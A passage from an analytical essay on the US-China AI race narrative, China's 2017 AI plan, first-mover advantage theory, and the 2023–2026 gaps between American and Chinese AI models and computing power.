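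Companies have also drawn opposite conclusions from the same race. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China can't build powerful AI first. The chipmaker Nvidia calls the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Each policy suits the interests or outlook of the company that favours it, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but doesn't refute it. The companies did not invent the race narrative by themselves, since defence analysts at CNAS and officials at the Pentagon were making a similar case between 2017 and 2020. Transformer also accepts that some advocates are sincere.

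### The same argument in China

China's State Council justified its plan by saying that the major developed countries were already competing for control of AI. The Obama administration had issued three reports on AI in 2016, including a national research plan, and the foreword to Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) presents China's plan as part of the competition that followed.

The order of events doesn't prove influence. The best evidence of it in 2017 is still the similarity Ding's sources noticed between the American and Chinese documents. The connection is clearer in 2018. In *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, Tan (2018) told the standing committee of China's legislature that the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France and Russia all had national AI strategies. He singled out the American research plan of October 2016 for its emphasis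 on general AI. Chinese lawmakers heard that the United States was pursuing AGI before American lawmakers heard the same about China.

Tan was hopeful about China's prospects but spent much of the lecture on its weaknesses. China published more AI papers than any other country but ranked 34th in how often they were cited. By LinkedIn's count, the United States had more than 850,000 AI professionals and China had about 50,000. No Chinese firm made the top ten in a ranking of AI chip companies. Tan said China was still following others in basic theory. He also cited the Oxford estimate that put China's AI capabilities at half of America's. Ding had published that estimate partly to calm exaggerated fears of China, but in Beijing it was treated as a reason to work harder.

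Tan repeated the plan's call to "seize the strategic initiative" and gave a reason to hurry that is not in the plan: no company had yet gained a monopoly in AI, so the technology giants were all trying to occupy the best positions. But he also warned of a bubble, saying that after AlphaGo's victory, local governments and investors had "swarmed like bees" into AI with unrealistic plans. He said general AI was still in its "starting phase" and officials should not expect quick results.

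One lecture can't represent the views of all Chinese strategists, but it fits what Allen heard from officials and executives in China that year. In his CNAS report, Allen described a "large" gap between American commentary on Chinese AI and the facts as he had come to see them. In both countries, people who wanted more money and attention for AI said their own country risked falling behind.

### Is the race a Western invention?

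Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued early on against this way of talking in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They argued that the rhetoric alone can make cooperation harder and push countries into competing, while an actual race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and raises the risk of conflict. They still counted China's announced goals among the real changes behind the rhetoric.

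Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence, and to lasting dominance through it, "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He accepts that a point may come when the leader in AI can keep its advantage indefinitely, but he denies that China has been visibly trying to reach that point first.

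Much of the later support for this view comes from the same circle of researchers. The Transformer article is based on a longer paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others, so it adds examples but not independent support. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, relying partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work. They add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The United States has at times loosened its chip controls, allowing Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

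### What Chinese leaders have said since 2017

Chinese policy offers a better test than American opinions about it, and the language of getting ahead has survived there. In April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since Xi Jinping's "front ranks" speech of October 2018. Xi acknowledged continuing weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies, and told officials to keep a firm hold on the initiative (主动权) in developing and governing AI. In October 2025 the Party's Central Committee called for China to seize the commanding heights of AI's industrial applications (抢占人工智能产业应用制高点), whereas the State Council had used "commanding heights" in 2017 for AI technology as a whole.

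Recent Chinese policy has focused on spreading the use of AI, whereas the 2017 plan set a goal of world leadership. The State Council's AI+ initiative of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry, science, public services and government. Its target is for more than 90% of the economy and society to be using new AI devices and agents by 2030. Transformer reports that the initiative doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Officials at China's main economic planning body have compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all of which mattered most once they were widely used.

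Chinese leaders have raised the subject of general AI, however, which weakens the critics' case. In April 2023 the Politburo asked officials to attach importance to developing general AI (通用人工智能), and the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises to "explore development paths" for it. Neither statement declares a race to AGI, because the Chinese term can mean general-purpose AI as well as a machine that equals a human mind. "Explore" is also a cautious verb for the plan to use, since it sets firm targets elsewhere.

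Transformer also argues that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need. This is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project but weaker evidence against a race between companies, since American firms have pursued AGI without such centralisation.

### Replies to the critics

Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report in which Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, calls AGI the company's primary objective. The critics reply that Chinese firms spend far less, noting that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. That comparison sets a start-up against the best-funded company in its field and leaves out Alibaba, which has large revenues. Chinese researchers also disagree about how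 to build AGI. Some prominent scientists doubt that ever-larger language models will get there, because they think true AGI must have a body and learn from the physical world.

Governments can also change their intentions or hide them. Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not obviously talk or behave as if it were racing to superintelligence, "at any rate in public", and they note a 2025 NBC News report that Chinese discussion of superintelligence had begun. Aschenbrenner expected the Party to "wake up" to AGI eventually and then to be a formidable competitor. An American official could accept Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of the present and still want to prepare for that.

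Preparing for a race can start one. In March 2023, according to USCC, the State Council gave foreign "containment" as a reason to speed up China's technological self-reliance. The China analyst Samm Sacks was in Shanghai when the White House released the Action Plan, and heard a Chinese participant at a meeting complain that the Action Plan's first line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. If this continues, the race narrative could become accurate, even though it never described the 2017 plan well.

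The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). That same month, President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Rendall and colleagues. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but did not say what these would be.

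## Do early leaders in AI keep their advantage?

The State Council assumed that an early lead in AI would last. Business researchers had debated the same assumption about companies since the 1980s. Lieberman and Montgomery (1988) reviewed the theory and evidence in *First-Mover Advantages* and found three ways a pioneering firm gains an advantage and four ways later entrants do. Each probably has a counterpart in AI.

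| Mechanism | Who gains | Likely form in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from experience; winning research races | Leader | Skill at training large models; data from users; patents |
| Control of scarce inputs | Leader | Advanced chips; top researchers |
| Customers' switching costs | Leader | Software written for one firm's chips; technical standards |
| Free-riding on the pioneer's investment | Follower | Published methods; models that anyone can download |
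| Waiting until uncertainty clears | Follower | Letting others find out which designs work |
| A change of technology | Follower | A new approach that makes old skills less valuable |
| The leader's inertia | Follower | A leader with too much money tied up in an old approach |

The evidence that pioneers win is weaker than the popularity of the phrase "first-mover advantage" suggests. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the two researchers found that many samples of "pioneers" included firms that had entered a market after the real first mover failed. Omitting those failures makes going first look safer than it is. Marvin Lieberman later became perhaps the field's most outspoken sceptic.

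Countries also differ from firms. A country can lose its best company and stay ahead if another domestic company takes over, but it has less control over its knowledge than a firm does, because its scientists publish, change employers and emigrate.

### How followers catch up

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron made the classic case for latecomers in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962). Germany and Russia industrialised after Britain and could borrow machines and methods that British firms had taken decades to develop, so their growth came in faster spurts once it began. But latecomers had to raise a lot of capital quickly. Gerschenkron argued that this took new institutions: large investment banks in Germany, and the state itself in Russia, which was further behind.

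Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, looked for imitation in two decades of computer science papers. If Chinese researchers were following American ones, their topics should have resembled American topics after a delay. The delay disappeared in 2018, only a year after the plan, so the plan is unlikely to have caused the change. Chinese researchers had caught up in their choice of topics, but their papers still trailed on measures of quality.

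Min and colleagues credited China's progress in AI to open access to papers and algorithms, Chinese scientists with experience abroad, and weakly protected data. This is good evidence that followers can free-ride on leaders' research, and it suggests talent is hard for one country to monopolise. Papers that Chinese and American researchers wrote together were cited more often than papers from either country alone.

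### Inventing a technology or spreading it

Jeffrey Ding, whose 2018 index put China well behind the United States, later questioned whether being first matters much. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues against the "leading sectors" theory, in which the country that is first to adopt a disruptive technology and dominates the new industries becomes the leading power. In its review of the book, the IMF (2024) describes this theory as widely accepted.

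Ding thinks the first-mover thesis is wrong for general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computing, which have uses in almost every industry. Most of the economic gain comes over decades, as factories and offices reorganise around the technology. The advantage therefore goes to the country that spreads it most widely, which depends more on a large supply of competent engineers than on a few brilliant laboratories.

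Japan is one of Ding's cases. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and much of the semiconductor industry, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States, but it never did. Ding argues that this was because American universities trained far more people in computing and American businesses used computers across more of the economy. This can't be the full explanation, since Japan's property and stock market bubble burst at the start of the 1990s and its workforce later began to shrink. Ding's theory is also about economic strength over decades, so it doesn't rule out a shorter military advantage for whoever is first.

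If he is right, the AI+ initiative is a better route to lasting strength than the 2017 goal of being first. Some local governments already pay companies more for applying AI than for inventing it. According to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, Hangzhou gives companies one million yuan for making a model open-source and five million for products used in manufacturing and heavy industry. Local governments also typically cover 30% to 60% of what AI firms pay to rent computing power.

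Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, argue that deployment will decide the first-mover advantage and that China may already be years ahead in deployment. They cite its industrial robots and its 18 fully automated port terminals. But much of this is a kind of automation that predates today's AI models, and they report that 40% of American and European firms use AI but give no Chinese figure for comparison. Ding himself argued in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2023) that China was worse at spreading new technology than at producing it.

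### The gap in models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, American companies built every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The United States kept its lead, but Chinese companies matched each advance within little more than a year. China's supposed advantage in data was not enough to put it ahead.

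DeepSeek's R1 shows how quickly the gap between a leader and a follower can close and reopen. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, on 20 January 2025. R1 scored 139.3 on the index, against 136.6 for OpenAI's o1-mini, though the margins of error overlap. By then OpenAI had released the full o1, which scored 142.7, and in April its o3 reached 147.1, according to Epoch AI.

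Williams (2025), in *Winning the Defining Contest*, wrote that narratives of American AI leadership "collapsed" when DeepSeek's R1 appeared. R1's scores suggest that it was close behind the leading models rather than ahead of them. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for the company but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

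Estimates of the lag in 2026 range from four to nine months. NIST, the US government's standards institute, put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. V4 was also cheaper to run than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven tests. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged by an average of four months since January. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports the same figure from Mozilla for Chinese open-weight models. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a possible lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers), among other reasons.

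In July the Chinese company Moonshot had seemed to close the gap with its model Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. But on a wider set of 35 tests that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

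Some analysts give the gap as a percentage instead:

- Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026).
- Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a "record-low" 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).
- The state newspaper's own report, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put it at about 3% in October and also called it the lowest on record.

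These figures don't form a single series, since June's record low is more than twice April's figure. They also don't show how long a lead lasts. The lag in months is a more useful measure for the first-mover thesis.

China's strongest position is in open-weight models. NIST (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out, though still behind the leading American models. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, so China's position doesn't depend on any one of them.

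The phone maker Xiaomi released its MiMo series in 2025, and within a year it handled nearly a fifth of the text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models. The food-delivery company Meituan reached OpenRouter's top three in the month it released LongCat 2.0. At least on OpenRouter, customers switch easily, and an early start gives a model's maker little protection. China's lead in open-weight models also gives little protection, because competitors can download and study the models.

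### The gap in computing power

The United States has a much larger lead in chips. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Chinese site, in Inner Mongolia, at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 in early 2028. These estimates are based on satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements, and compare single sites, not whole countries.

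Chip production shows why the gap is hard to close. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine. Multiplied together, these figures imply that Nvidia's lead in total computing power produced would fall from roughly 200 times to 100, leaving Huawei's output at about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028.

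The American lead in AI computing power is the best evidence that scarce inputs can give an early leader an advantage, but that lead depends on government policy as well as an early start. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. The United States could therefore lose much of its lead by loosening its export rules.

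Developers can switch models more easily than chips. Many have built their software around CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, and Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable". It expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. Switching is still possible, since Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips.

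Technical standards could create similar costs, but there is less evidence that they do. In March 2026, China's industry ministry issued the country's first full set of national standards for humanoid robots, according to American Affairs. These standards would give China a lasting advantage abroad only if foreign manufacturers adopted them.

A large lead in chips has so far produced only a modest lead in models, probably because followers can copy methods much more easily than they can copy chip factories. Computing power may matter more as companies use it to run large numbers of AI agents, since a follower that builds an equally good model still needs chips to run it.

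### Has China met the plan's targets?

China roughly met the plan's technical goals for 2020 and 2025, which were modest. The State Council wanted China to be in step with advanced world levels by 2020, and the findings of Min and colleagues support the view that it was in research topics, but not in quality. By 2025, the State Council wanted some Chinese technologies and applications to lead the world. In November 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found a growing number of Chinese companies at the global frontier of open-weight models, although the best American models were still ahead overall. This is enough to meet the plan's goal of leading in some technologies, but not Eric Schmidt's version of the goal, which was that China would be "better than us" by 2025.

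The output targets are harder to judge. China's core AI industry reportedly passed one trillion yuan in 2025, which would meet the 2030 target five years early. Confirming this would require an official figure that counts the same kinds of company as the State Council's target did. Otherwise, the apparent growth could come from a wider definition of "core".

Even a reliable figure would measure the size of China's AI industry, not its lead. If the industry grew tenfold while America's grew twentyfold, China could pass its target and fall further behind. A company can also be technically strong and earn little. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was 105 million US dollars (roughly 750 million yuan), according to NIST. That is about 0.2% of the plan's output target for the year. Z.ai went on to release what was probably the world's best open-weight model.

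### When a lead might last

The best argument for a lasting lead, and the one behind the dominance doctrine, is that even a small lead could grow if AI speeds up AI research and perhaps chip-making. Rendall and colleagues think this may already be starting, with AI coding agents doing work for AI developers. Computing power could strengthen the effect, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and serve more customers, then spend the income on more chips. ICDS (2025), an Estonian security think tank, quotes the researcher Lennart Heim: "compute advantage compounds into a broader economic advantage over time".

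China's record of catching up may not be a good guide to what happens if a leading company keeps its best model for its own research. Chinese companies could learn from American models because American companies published research and sold access to their systems. A company that withheld its best model would give them less to copy. Rendall and colleagues also report counterarguments. Spies might steal the model, rivals might find countermeasures to new weapons, and new ideas would still have to pass through procurement and production before they changed much.

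Even without such a feedback loop, a constant lag can matter more as AI improves. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI models can complete half the time, based on how long those tasks would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. As an illustration rather than a forecast, the table assumes that the doubling continues and that a follower always stays six months behind.

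| Time from now | Leader's tasks | Follower's tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 27 hours | 8.5 hours | 18.5 hours |
| 3.6 months | 54 hours | 17 hours | 37 hours |
| 7.2 months | 108 hours | 34 hours | 74 hours |
| 12 months | 272 hours | 86 hours | 186 hours |

The lag stays at six months and the leader's tasks remain 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, times as long as the follower's, but the difference in hours grows tenfold in a year. With a four-month lag, the follower would now manage tasks of 12.5 hours, and with a nine-month lag, 4.8 hours. In each case, it reaches the leader's present level once the lag has passed. The leader gains a lasting advantage only if it can use that time to do something the follower can't later undo or match.

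A feedback loop would change the lag. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the leader's AI halved its own doubling time to 1.8 months while the follower's stayed at 3.6. After a year, the follower would need another 18 months to reach the level the leader had already reached. But researchers usually measure a lag by how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. That would be only nine months, so a runaway lead could look fairly ordinary at first.

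It is too early to tell from the record whether this is happening. A lag of nine months, the top of Ahmed's range, would be longer than the average from 2023 to 2025 but well short of the maximum of 14 months. Tighter controls on chips and distillation could produce a lag that long without any feedback loop. The evidence for a feedback loop would be stronger if the lag kept growing even when Chinese companies had enough chips and could still study the best American models.
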